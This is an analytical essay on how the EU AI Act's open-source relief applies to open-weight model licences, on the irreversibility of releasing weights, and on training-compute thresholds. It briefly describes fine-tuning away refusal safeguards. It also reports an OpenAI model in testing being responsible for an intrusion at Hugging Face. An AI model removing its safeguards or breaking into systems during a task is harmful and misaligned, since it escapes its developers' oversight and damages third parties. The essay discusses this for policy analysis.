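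Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for download in July 2026, is a more recent case. The licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page opens with wording from the MIT licence, which lets people "deal in the Software without restriction", and then adds restrictions. A business that sells access to models "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Internal use and use through Moonshot's certified partners are exempt.

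Under the guidelines, Kimi K3 does not qualify for the relief because large resellers need a separate commercial licence. If Moonshot charges for that licence, it is probably monetising the model as well. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold for needing one "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven companies already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

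Willison notes that Moonshot consistently calls K3 "open weight" and never "open source", so K3 is not a case of open-washing. But a company can be honest about its licence and still not qualify for the relief.

The licence for its predecessor, Kimi K2, is harder to judge. It is the MIT licence with one added condition, which Maffulli (2025) raised on an OSI mailing list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". The Commission allows attribution requirements but rejects restrictions that depend on the number of users, and this condition requires attribution only above a user or revenue threshold. K2 probably passes, since a large company keeps every right and only has to show a name, but a provider couldn't be sure of that from the guidelines.

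### The permissive licences

The remaining licences are much simpler. OpenAI released gpt-oss "under an Apache 2.0 license to enable broad use and further research" (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*). Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" licence to copy, adapt and redistribute. DeepSeek's model card for V3.2 puts the weights and code under the MIT licence, which is shorter and about as permissive.

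DeepSeek's licensing used to be more restrictive. The European Open Source AI Index's *DeepSeek V3* entry lists that model, from December 2024, under the company's own licence agreement. Moonshot's licensing, by contrast, became more restrictive between K2 and K3. A developer can therefore gain or lose the relief from one release to the next by changing the licence, without changing the model.

Apertus also uses Apache 2.0, which EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announcement describes as allowing both research and commercial use. However, a copy of the original release's download page included the Swiss National AI Institute's *Apertus LLM Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), under which a user agrees to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" the two universities behind the model if third parties sue over how that user used it. The Commission wants access without payment "or other restrictions", so on a strict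 reading even Apertus could fail. That would be a silly result, and the Commission would be unlikely to insist on it, but universities that want the relief would be safer without the clause.

The table applies the Commission's guidelines to each licence. The verdicts are a reading of the guidelines, not rulings by the Commission.

| Model | Decisive term | Does the licence qualify? | Training data published? |
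|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Separate licence above 700 million users; multimodal rights withheld in the EU | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for model resellers above $20 million | No | Not among the licensed materials |
| Mistral Large 3 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | MIT | Yes | No |
| Apertus | Apache 2.0, originally with an indemnity clause | Almost certainly | Yes |

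### Permissive licence, secret data

Four models in the table qualify for the relief or almost certainly do, but only one of them comes with its training data. *Openness Index V1.0*, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, shows the same split. It gives gpt-oss-120b the top mark for its licence and zero for disclosing its pretraining data. A licence test does not take that disclosure into account.

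The Commission could not have used its guidelines to require the release of training data, because Article 53(2) lists what a provider has to make public and training data is not on the list. The training summary that every provider must publish fills part of the gap, but Liesenfeld and Dingemanse doubted from the start that it would be specific enough. The Act requires the summary to be "sufficiently detailed", and they expected the meaning of that phrase to become a "million dollar question".

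The OSI has a stricter standard. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), its Open Source AI Definition requires a developer to release the weights, the code, and either the training data or sufficiently detailed information about it, so releasing the weights alone is not enough.

In the Open Source Initiative discussion, the policy specialist explains that the definition doesn't require developers to share the data because datasets contain personal information and copyright differs between countries. If every item had to be free to share, a single copyrighted image in a dataset could immediately make every model trained on it proprietary, with all the legal duties that follow. Waiting for a perfect definition would also have let a large company define the term as requiring only open weights.

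The specialist also knew of no compliant system whose developer had withheld the dataset. Dingemanse replied that the definition still leaves too much room for bad faith, because a developer can label data as private or as obtainable for a fee. Neither named a developer that had done so.

Critics usually object that requiring data would exclude nearly every capable model, and there is good evidence for this. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its index, few developers took a fully open approach and no model got full marks. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* entry puts Apertus in the middle of three performance classes, while gpt-oss, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 3 are in the top class.

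Apertus is still a capable model. On six general language tests in the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus 70B 2509* model card, the 70-billion-weight version averages 67.5%, against 67.3% for the Llama 3.1 model of the same size and 69.8% for a slightly larger Alibaba model. These are the developers' own comparisons with older models, and the tests don't measure programming or long tasks. The results suggest that an open-data model can match a respectable commercial model from the year before, but they don't show that it can match the best.

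The objection is much weaker against limiting the relief to models with published data than against barring all other models from sale in Europe, which would be drastic. If the relief were limited this way, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would have to write two documents, and OpenAI and DeepSeek would also need a representative in the EU. People would lose access to a model only if its developer withdrew it over the paperwork, which is hard to imagine for companies of this size.

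The condition also need not require developers to publish the data itself. The Swiss AI Initiative provides scripts for reconstructing its training data, and the OSI's definition allows a detailed description instead. A developer with a good legal reason to publish neither could give the AI Office the technical file in confidence. The AI Office would learn most from the files of the companies that would lose the relief under such a rule.

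Agreed terms for describing these models would help buyers and journalists, but they wouldn't change who gets the relief, because Article 53(2) doesn't refer to such terms. The politicians' letter also asked the Commission to follow international work on a definition. According to EOLE's *Open source in the AI age*, the G7's digital ministers approved a text on shared language for AI openness in May 2026, with contributions from the OSI.

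### What happens to a false claim?

Providers decide for themselves whether their licence qualifies for the relief, without applying for it. A provider that decides its licence qualifies doesn't write the documents, and the AI Office may learn of this only when it asks for them. These provisions don't restrict what a provider calls its model, so Meta can keep calling Llama open source without breaching them, as long as it writes the documents required of providers without the relief.

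Llama is the best-known model family with a restrictive licence, but Meta released Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 before August 2025, so it has until August 2027 to make them comply. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and gets no such grace period, which makes K3 a more immediate test of the guidelines.

Open-source licences were not among the reported subjects of the AI Office's first formal requests, so there is little sign yet of how closely the Commission will examine them. The Commission may not have to find the cases itself, because, as it points out, Article 89(2) lets businesses that build on a model lodge a reasoned complaint against its provider. The same businesses go without documentation when a provider wrongly claims the relief.

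## Does a licence say anything about how dangerous a model is?

A model's licence is almost no indication of how dangerous the model is. Apache 2.0 deals with copyright and patents, and a developer can attach it to a mediocre chatbot or to a model that can break into corporate networks. Safety advocates therefore object to rewarding developers for their choice of licence, however permissive it is. They are right about licences, but their argument supports testing powerful models before release much more strongly than it supports removing the relief.

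### Nobody can take the weights back

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can delete every copy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one can still find a saved copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, makes a similar point in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Ending downloads slows the spread, and the developer can try to draw users away with a safer replacement.

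*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, which makes the open-weight GLM models.

A US order in June 2026 shows that a closed model can be withdrawn after release in a way that an open-weight model cannot. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because enforcing the order across a shared cloud service was impractical. They were offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Anthropic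 called the order disproportionate, and it may have been, but the company was able to carry it out. Zhipu launched the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and no government could switch off every copy of it.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can cheaply train the refusals out again. When AISI tested two leading Chinese open models on hacking tasks, safeguards barely got in the way, according to its report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. People can also weaken safeguards by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. Once one skilled person has removed a model's safeguards and uploaded the result, everyone else can use it.

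Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. AISI and its research partners found that this could be over ten times more effective at resisting malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. However, a user can still look up the missing information and give it to the model.

The developer also cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. It cannot watch for abuse there, ban accounts or fix a fault for all users at once, as a closed provider can.

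Supporters of open weights mostly accept these premises. Kapoor and colleagues listed the inability to withdraw weights or monitor their use among the distinctive properties of open models, and the industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that developers lose control of the weights they release. Z.AI gives away its own weights, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

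The decision to release a model is the developer's last effective point of control, but safety advocates go a bit too far when they conclude that it is the last one for everyone. The largest models need expensive hardware, so cloud companies still have some say over who runs them, and laboratories that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences whichever model a customer used. Developers can also release a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

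### Same weights, different licence

The licence plays no part in any of these steps. Kimi K3's licence, for example, requires large resellers to sign a separate agreement, so it fails the Commission's test. If Moonshot replaced it with the MIT licence, the new licence would pass, but the weights would be identical and anyone who could misuse K3 today could still misuse it in the same way.

Near-identical models can circulate with and without use restrictions even if the original developer plays no part. When people alter a model and upload their version, the original's restrictions do not reliably carry over, according to research that Tse and colleagues cite.

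K3's licence does affect how many people can easily use the model, because its terms make it harder for companies to sell access, and anyone without a rack of expensive chips needs such a company. But several companies offer access anyway, and they can log requests and cut off abusers, so hosted copies are probably not the ones to worry about most.

Models of very different ability can also share a licence. Both Apertus and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b use Apache 2.0, although the European index puts gpt-oss in a higher performance class. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical biological know-how relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A regulator could not infer that result from the Apache 2.0 licence.

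Open-weight models vary enormously in size. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) looked at the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is only a rough guide to ability, as they acknowledge, but a difference this large is hard to ignore.

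A restrictive licence might be a weak sign of a capable model, because developers have more reason to charge for their best work. Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3, but DeepSeek loosened its terms, so a regulator couldn't rely on licence terms to judge capability.

### Do use restrictions deter anyone?

Some licences forbid particular uses, such as weapons development. These terms probably influence companies that have assets to lose and customers who read contracts. A respectable firm might drop a legal but unpleasant product because its lawyers found a clause against it. It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is no record of products that nobody builds.

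Licence terms are much less likely to influence criminals. Someone planning to shut down a hospital's computers already risks prison, and a claim for breach of licence adds very little to that. The developer would also have to discover the misuse before it could sue, and it usually can't see what people do with their own copies.

Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. They conclude that access to the weights is a more pressing concern than the legal terms. This is one allegation, and an army is among the hardest parties to hold to a contract, so it doesn't show that licence terms never work.

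Hosting sites may have more practical influence, because they can write their own rules and remove models that someone has altered for harmful purposes, whatever the original licence allowed. China's cybersecurity standards committee still wants model providers and open-source communities to specify prohibited uses, according to Tse and colleagues, and doing so takes little effort.

The Commission's guidelines have a flaw: a cautious lawyer may tell a developer to delete the safety terms from its licence to qualify for the relief. This is less serious than it looks, because the deleted terms would mainly have restrained people who were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

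### The relief waives paperwork

Defenders of the relief reply that the licence test only determines who has to do some paperwork and wasn't designed to measure danger. Tse and colleagues note that the safety duties for models with systemic risk apply to open-licence providers too.

This reply rebuts the claim that the relief is a safety loophole. The technical file it waives might still help the AI Office spot a dangerous model below the compute threshold, but only slightly, because the EU's form has no field for test scores.

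A dangerous model can fall outside the safety duties for reasons unrelated to its licence. ESM3, a protein-design model, would be subject to the duty to assess and reduce risks, for instance by limiting access, only if it counted as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that this does not seem possible under the current rules. Requiring ESM3's developer to write the waived documents would not bring the model under that duty.

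### Closed models leak too

Supporters of open weights also object to treating closed models as safe. Thieves can steal a closed model's weights, rivals can copy its behaviour, and criminals can use it through an ordinary account.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed case of theft of model weights as of December 2025. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks AI, an American start-up that runs models for other businesses, disclosed in November 2026 that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights. In its first disclosure, in October, the company said it had found no such access. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief, but the case shows that keeping weights private takes more than not publishing them.

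Copying is more common. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic has accused Alibaba of doing this with Anthropic's models on a large scale. According to PPC Land, Anthropic bans the accounts involved but concedes that it often can't identify them until much of the copying has happened.

The July intrusion at Hugging Face is the most awkward case for closed developers. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still testing the model responsible. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face (James, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, 2026). A developer that can monitor its model may still fail to notice what the model is doing, or be slow to tell anyone.

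These cases are a good reason to examine a closed model's defences before assuming that they work, as Kapoor and colleagues advise, and to test closed models as strictly as open ones. A closed developer can still repair controls that have failed, which an open developer can't do for copies that others have downloaded, but none of this makes the licence a better measure of danger.

### Can outsiders fix the flaws?

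Another reply is that open-source software has historically let many people inspect the code and repair its faults. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that open weights make it more likely, but not certain, that someone will find harmful flaws.

Repairing an open model's flaws is harder. People who run a web server want its security holes fixed because the holes put them in danger, but someone using a model to write malware wants the version without the fix, and nobody can make them update. Attackers may also study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

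The comparison with software works well for faults that hurt the user, such as bias or unreliable answers, but badly for deliberate misuse. Defenders gain from having their own capable models, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. Whether they gain more than attackers probably differs between hacking and biology, because a defender can sometimes patch a system within hours, while a vaccine takes far longer.

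### Amodei's statement and the reply to it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the biology example in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei denied that the company had ever called for a ban and described open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good".

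Amodei worries most that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful AI, a risk that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may increase this second risk, but a ban on business use would do little to reduce it, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning such attacks.

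Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips for China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (whether the model itself pursues harmful aims). Amodei welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable models developed by start-ups and universities, and wanted tests to settle whether open weights add risk.

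Techdirt (2026), a technology blog, replied that Anthropic was opposing a ban while asking the government to remove the conditions that make good open models possible. The blog argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, "the distillation crackdown adds nothing on safety" and simply hurts cheaper competitors. It also warned that compulsory testing can turn into box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford.

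The point about distillation is only half right. Amodei wants the crackdown mainly to slow down authoritarian states, which safety testing before public release would not do. But the crackdown adds little to testing as a measure against misuse, and it would suit Anthropic.

The complaint about cost is weak for the models Amodei has in mind, since a developer that can afford to train one can probably afford to test it. A bigger danger for open developers is a test they can't pass. Today's safeguards mostly don't survive retraining. If examiners require safeguards that do, every open model with a dangerous ability fails, and the testing rule becomes a ban on the strongest open models. Tse and colleagues come close to accepting this when they propose that an open-weight model should cross a danger threshold at a lower capability level than a closed one. Developers might be able to pass by filtering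 the training data.

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models and, according to Axios, was valued at $965 billion in May and is preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to the Trump administration, see closed companies' warnings as an attempt at regulatory capture. OpenAI issued similar warnings in Washington that week and signed the letter defending open weights a few days later.

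The letter's organiser, Nvidia, sells chips to companies that want to run models themselves. According to The Next Web, Zhipu's shares rose 33% when it launched GLM-5.2 and cited the shutdown of Anthropic's models as proof that customers couldn't rely on American ones. These motives are a reason to distrust either side's forecasts about competition or defence, but they don't affect whether anyone can recall the weights.

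### What European groups want

European safety groups have mostly asked for equal treatment of equally capable models. The Centre for Future Generations wants how openly developers can release a model to depend on how safe they have shown it to be. It warns that the AI Act must not subject closed models to rigorous scrutiny while letting similarly capable open ones reach the public with minimal oversight.

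Above the compute threshold, the Act already imposes the same safety duties on both. The Centre therefore worries more about enforcement and about capable models below the threshold than about the open-source relief. CEPS (2026), another Brussels think tank, also sees little need for a new law, because the systemic-risk rules already apply to foreign developers that place a model on the European market.

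According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the Commission in a letter to be ready to use all its powers, from evaluations to removal from the market. Removal would work reasonably well against a closed model, but to have much effect on an open-weight model, the Commission has to act before release.

Europe alone can't prevent the misuse of open-weight models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls such misuse a shared international interest, because both the files and the risks cross borders easily. A developer that stays out of the European market can still publish weights that an attacker uses against a European hospital.

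### What follows for weak models

Developers have a strong reason to test a capable model before release, because they can't recall the copies afterwards. A month of testing delays the use of a harmless model by a month, but skipping the tests could leave a dangerous model permanently in circulation. The tests should include versions that the testers have deliberately retrained for harm, because an attacker may modify the published model.

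This reasoning applies only if the model can cause serious harm, because permanence alone doesn't make a release dangerous. Amodei wants to leave weak models alone, and Tse and colleagues recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier, so a closed developer and an open one roughly agree on this point.

Refusing the relief to a model, whether weak or dangerous, would make its developer write about 3,000 words of documentation, but it would not require any safety tests or make the weights possible to recall. The EU requires those tests only for models in the systemic-risk class, so safety depends on how well it identifies those models before their developers release them.

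## How well does training compute pick out the riskier models?

Training compute is a very good indicator of how expensive a model is, but only a rough and worsening indicator of how dangerous it is. When the EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, it was hard to build a leading model with less. Developers have since learned to build much better models with the same compute, and some open-weight models well under the threshold now outperform an older model well over it.

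### Why count operations?

The legislators cared about what models can do, but they had no agreed way to measure it. Even for the lower threshold, at which a model counts as general-purpose, the European Commission decided that it was not feasible to list the necessary capabilities precisely.

A count of training operations is a crude measure of risk, but a developer can estimate it before there is a model to test. It also depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data, so a developer cannot lower it by making a model half as big and training it on twice as much text.

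Compute also bears some relation to danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call it "risk-tracking" because it is indicative of a model's loss, its capabilities and its risks. (Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

Training compute predicts a model's loss more closely than its capabilities, and its capabilities more closely than its risk. With a given training method, loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. A model's capabilities at a given loss depend a lot on how the developer trains it afterwards, and how much harm follows depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

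### Doing the sum

The annex to the guidelines describes two methods. A provider can use either, or another, as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

One method works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word. To process one token, the model performs two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per weight, which gives the factor of six.

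Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the threshold.

The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 counts only some of its weights because the model is a mixture of experts, which is divided into many blocks and uses only a few of them for any one token. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about a third of the threshold.

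The formula is easy to misapply because the Commission defines P as the total number of weights. Using all 671 billion gives DeepSeek-V3 a figure of 6.0 × 10^25, six times the threshold. But the Commission offers this formula only for "dense" models, which use every weight for every token. Its general rule is to multiply the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, which means counting only the 37 billion weights that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token. The lower figure is almost certainly right, but a worked example for a mixture-of-experts model would have made the Commission's method clearer.

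The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b reports 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which is N × L in hours. For the same chip, the Commission's example uses a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50%. With those assumptions, training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.5, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

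Utilisation is the least certain input for an outsider. DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train V3, on a Chinese-market version of the H100 with the same peak speed. At 50% utilisation, that is 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.5 times the figure calculated from the model's design. The two estimates agree if utilisation averaged about 33%. DeepSeek would know its own utilisation, but anyone checking its declaration would have to guess.

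The guess doesn't matter much for gpt-oss-120b. Even at an impossible 100%, the total would be 7.5 × 10^24. (The chips can do twice as many operations a second at lower precision, and the Commission counts every operation equally, but OpenAI would still have needed about 67% utilisation to reach the threshold.)

### Where the models fall

The table uses the design method for every model except gpt-oss-120b. The inputs are the developers' published figures except where marked.

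| Model | Inputs | Training compute (FLOP) | Against 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion weights, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Over |
| Kimi K3 | Assumed: 90 billion active weights, 15 to 36 trillion tokens | 0.8 to 1.9 × 10^25 | Unclear |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion weights, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | Under |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million H100-hours; assumed utilisation of 50% | 3.7 × 10^24 | Under |
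| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion active weights, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | Under |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion active weights, 22 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10^24 | Under |
| Mistral Large 3 | 41 billion active weights, number of tokens undisclosed | Reaches 10^25 at 41 trillion tokens | Probably under |

The Kimi K3 row is only illustrative. According to Reuters' *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion weights in total, but its training compute depends on how many it uses per token. Its predecessor, K2, used about 3.2% of its weights, and the same share of K3 would be about 90 billion. The upper token figure, 36 trillion, comes from two small models in the Commission's annex. With 90 billion active weights, K3 would cross the compute threshold at about 18.5 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount of data for a large model in 2026. Moonshot must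 know whether K3 crossed it, but nobody else can tell from the total number of weights.

DeepSeek made V3.2, the later version whose licence qualifies for the relief, by training V3 further. The Commission treats all the training that a provider does on a model as part of one lifecycle, so V3.2's total includes the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used for V3. DeepSeek would have had to triple that figure to reach 10^25 FLOP, which it is unlikely to have done.

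These sums leave out some compute that a provider would have to include. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and generating private training data, even any samples the developer discarded. For the 10^23 threshold, it counts only compute that directly changes the weights, so the same model can have two official totals.

### Better models with less compute

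Apertus took nearly twice as much training compute as either gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-V3, yet the European Open Source AI Index puts it in a lower performance class than both. The classes are coarse, but if compute tracked ability closely, Apertus would rank above the other two.

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are an even better test, because Meta and DeepSeek released them only five months apart, in July and December 2024. In DeepSeek's own comparison of the two models before fine-tuning, V3 scored higher on most benchmarks, with less than a tenth of the training compute. A developer's comparison tends to favour its own model, but even equal results would count against the threshold, which puts Llama in the top class and leaves DeepSeek-V3 out.

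The same thing happens at the lower compute threshold, in the European Commission's own examples. A language model with 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train because its developer used a very large amount of text, so it is presumed to be general-purpose. Another with 3.8 billion weights took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and is not. The smaller model is unlikely to be the more capable of the two.

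Training compute is still informative when it differs a thousandfold between two models. A model trained with 10^22 FLOP is very unlikely to rival the best models of its day, and a regulator can safely ignore most such models. But most of the models in the table are within a factor of ten of the threshold, and in that range data and training methods seem to matter at least as much as compute.

### Sixfold a year

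Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling. Researchers can't track this on one benchmark for long, because once every new model gets nearly full marks, the benchmark can't show which is better. Ho and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that puts many benchmarks on one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each AI model together, so models that never took the same test can be compared.

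Algorithmic efficiency improves an estimated sixfold a year, so a developer could reach the same ability a year later with a sixth of the compute. An ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two, which is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

In the three years since the negotiators chose the number, sixfold annual gains would have reduced 10^25 to about 4.6 × 10^22, which is below the line at which a model counts as general-purpose. It is hard to believe that a model trained with so little compute could match the best models of 2023 on every task. Gains on benchmarks may not carry over to everything else a model does, and methods that save a lot of compute in large models may save less in small ones. But the conclusion holds even at a much lower rate. At threefold a year, 10^25 falls to 1.1 × 10^24 after two years and 3.7 × 10^23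 after three.

Ho and colleagues found a higher rate than earlier researchers did, but the results are broadly consistent. Their method measures models' test scores rather than danger, and the compute needed for some dangerous abilities could fall faster or slower than the average.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Closed developers rarely say how much compute they use, so a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attracted attention in December 2026. Kaplan also led the 2020 scaling paper that the Commission cites for its formula. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates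 of the compute used for Claude had typically been too high.

In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) quotes Anthropic as adding that "in many cases they used considerably less", and reports a clarification that the figure includes training done after the main run. backslashN calls this really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter points out that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have used more, and that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require.

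The disclosure is about 10^26, ten times the EU's line. A model can be well under that and still well over 10^25, so the disclosure doesn't show that the EU's line has failed. But it is a strong reason not to raise the line to 10^26, the figure that a US executive order, since revoked, used for its reporting rule. At that level, most of the year's Claude models, including some of the best in the world, would have fallen outside the EU's presumption of systemic risk.

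If outsiders usually overestimate training compute, as Kaplan's remark suggests, the AI Office can't use their estimates to catch a provider that declares too little.

### Distillation and thinking time

Distillation gives a small "student" model some of the ability of a large "teacher" with much less compute. The European Commission lets a provider leave the compute used to train the teacher out of the student's total.

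Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from Behemoth, a much larger model that was still in training when Maverick came out. Behemoth uses 288 billion weights per token. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, roughly the size of the Llama 4 dataset, it took about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Maverick still falls well below the threshold because its own training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

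Even this result depends on how the Commission counts the compute Behemoth used as Maverick's teacher. Running a model without updating its weights takes about two operations per weight per token. For Behemoth to read all 22 trillion of Maverick's training tokens once would take about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the threshold. Meta says it got most of the teacher's predictions while training Behemoth itself, so the Commission presumably leaves out the compute used to make them. If the Commission counted that compute towards Maverick, Maverick could end up in the top class.

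The guidelines require a developer that starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models, to include the compute that produced them. So a developer that shrinks a large model by removing parts of it probably has to count the large model's total compute, while one that trains a new small model on the large model's answers doesn't, even if the two small models are equally capable.

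A developer distilling a rival's closed model must count the compute used to generate its private training data. But the rival ran that computation on a model whose size is secret, so the developer would have to guess the amount.

The training compute count excludes the compute a model uses to answer users, even though many models now give better answers if they reason for longer before replying. Recital 111 covers only activities intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", which probably include the practice attempts a model makes while it learns to reason.

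With open weights, the user decides how much reasoning the model does. gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion weights per token, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes around 10^15 FLOP, less than a billionth of what OpenAI used to train the model. A user could run a million such attempts at a hard problem and keep the best one, using less than a thousandth of the training compute. A training-compute threshold can't account for this additional compute, whatever level the EU sets.

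### A protein model far below the line

The threshold sometimes misses a model because the danger has little to do with scale. *The Case for ESM3*, published in May 2026, looks at ESM3, a family of protein-design models in three sizes. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion weights.

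*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* sets out seven steps from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. It concludes that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. The researchers have not tested this judgement in experiments, and they cite other scientists who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much risk in practice. ESM3 is therefore a plausible but unproven example of a risky model that training compute fails to pick out.

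The paper lists the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, on 771 billion tokens. If the weight and token counts are right, that figure is far too high, because the Commission's formula gives 6 × 1.4 billion weights × 771 billion tokens, or about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-weight version, which people can use only through the developer's servers.

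The paper puts the downloadable model's training compute at ten times the Commission's 10^23 threshold, so the model is excluded only by the Commission's other criterion, the ability to generate language, images or video. On the corrected figure, the model fails both criteria, and its compute is about 1/1,500 of the systemic-risk threshold. The EU could not lower the threshold enough to cover this model without also covering a vast number of harmless ones.

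Nor can the Commission simply designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, because only a general-purpose model can be in that class. This is odd, since Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The paper suggests several ways out:

- The Commission could read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include a model that does many different tasks within biology, and then designate ESM3.
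- It could rewrite its guidelines to say so, which needs no one else's consent.
- The EU could amend the Act so that a model can be designated whether or not it is general-purpose.
- It could use other laws, such as export controls on goods with military uses.

The researchers prefer designation combined with new guidelines. That seems sensible as a short-term fix, though a company with a narrow scientific tool could fairly object to having it called general-purpose.

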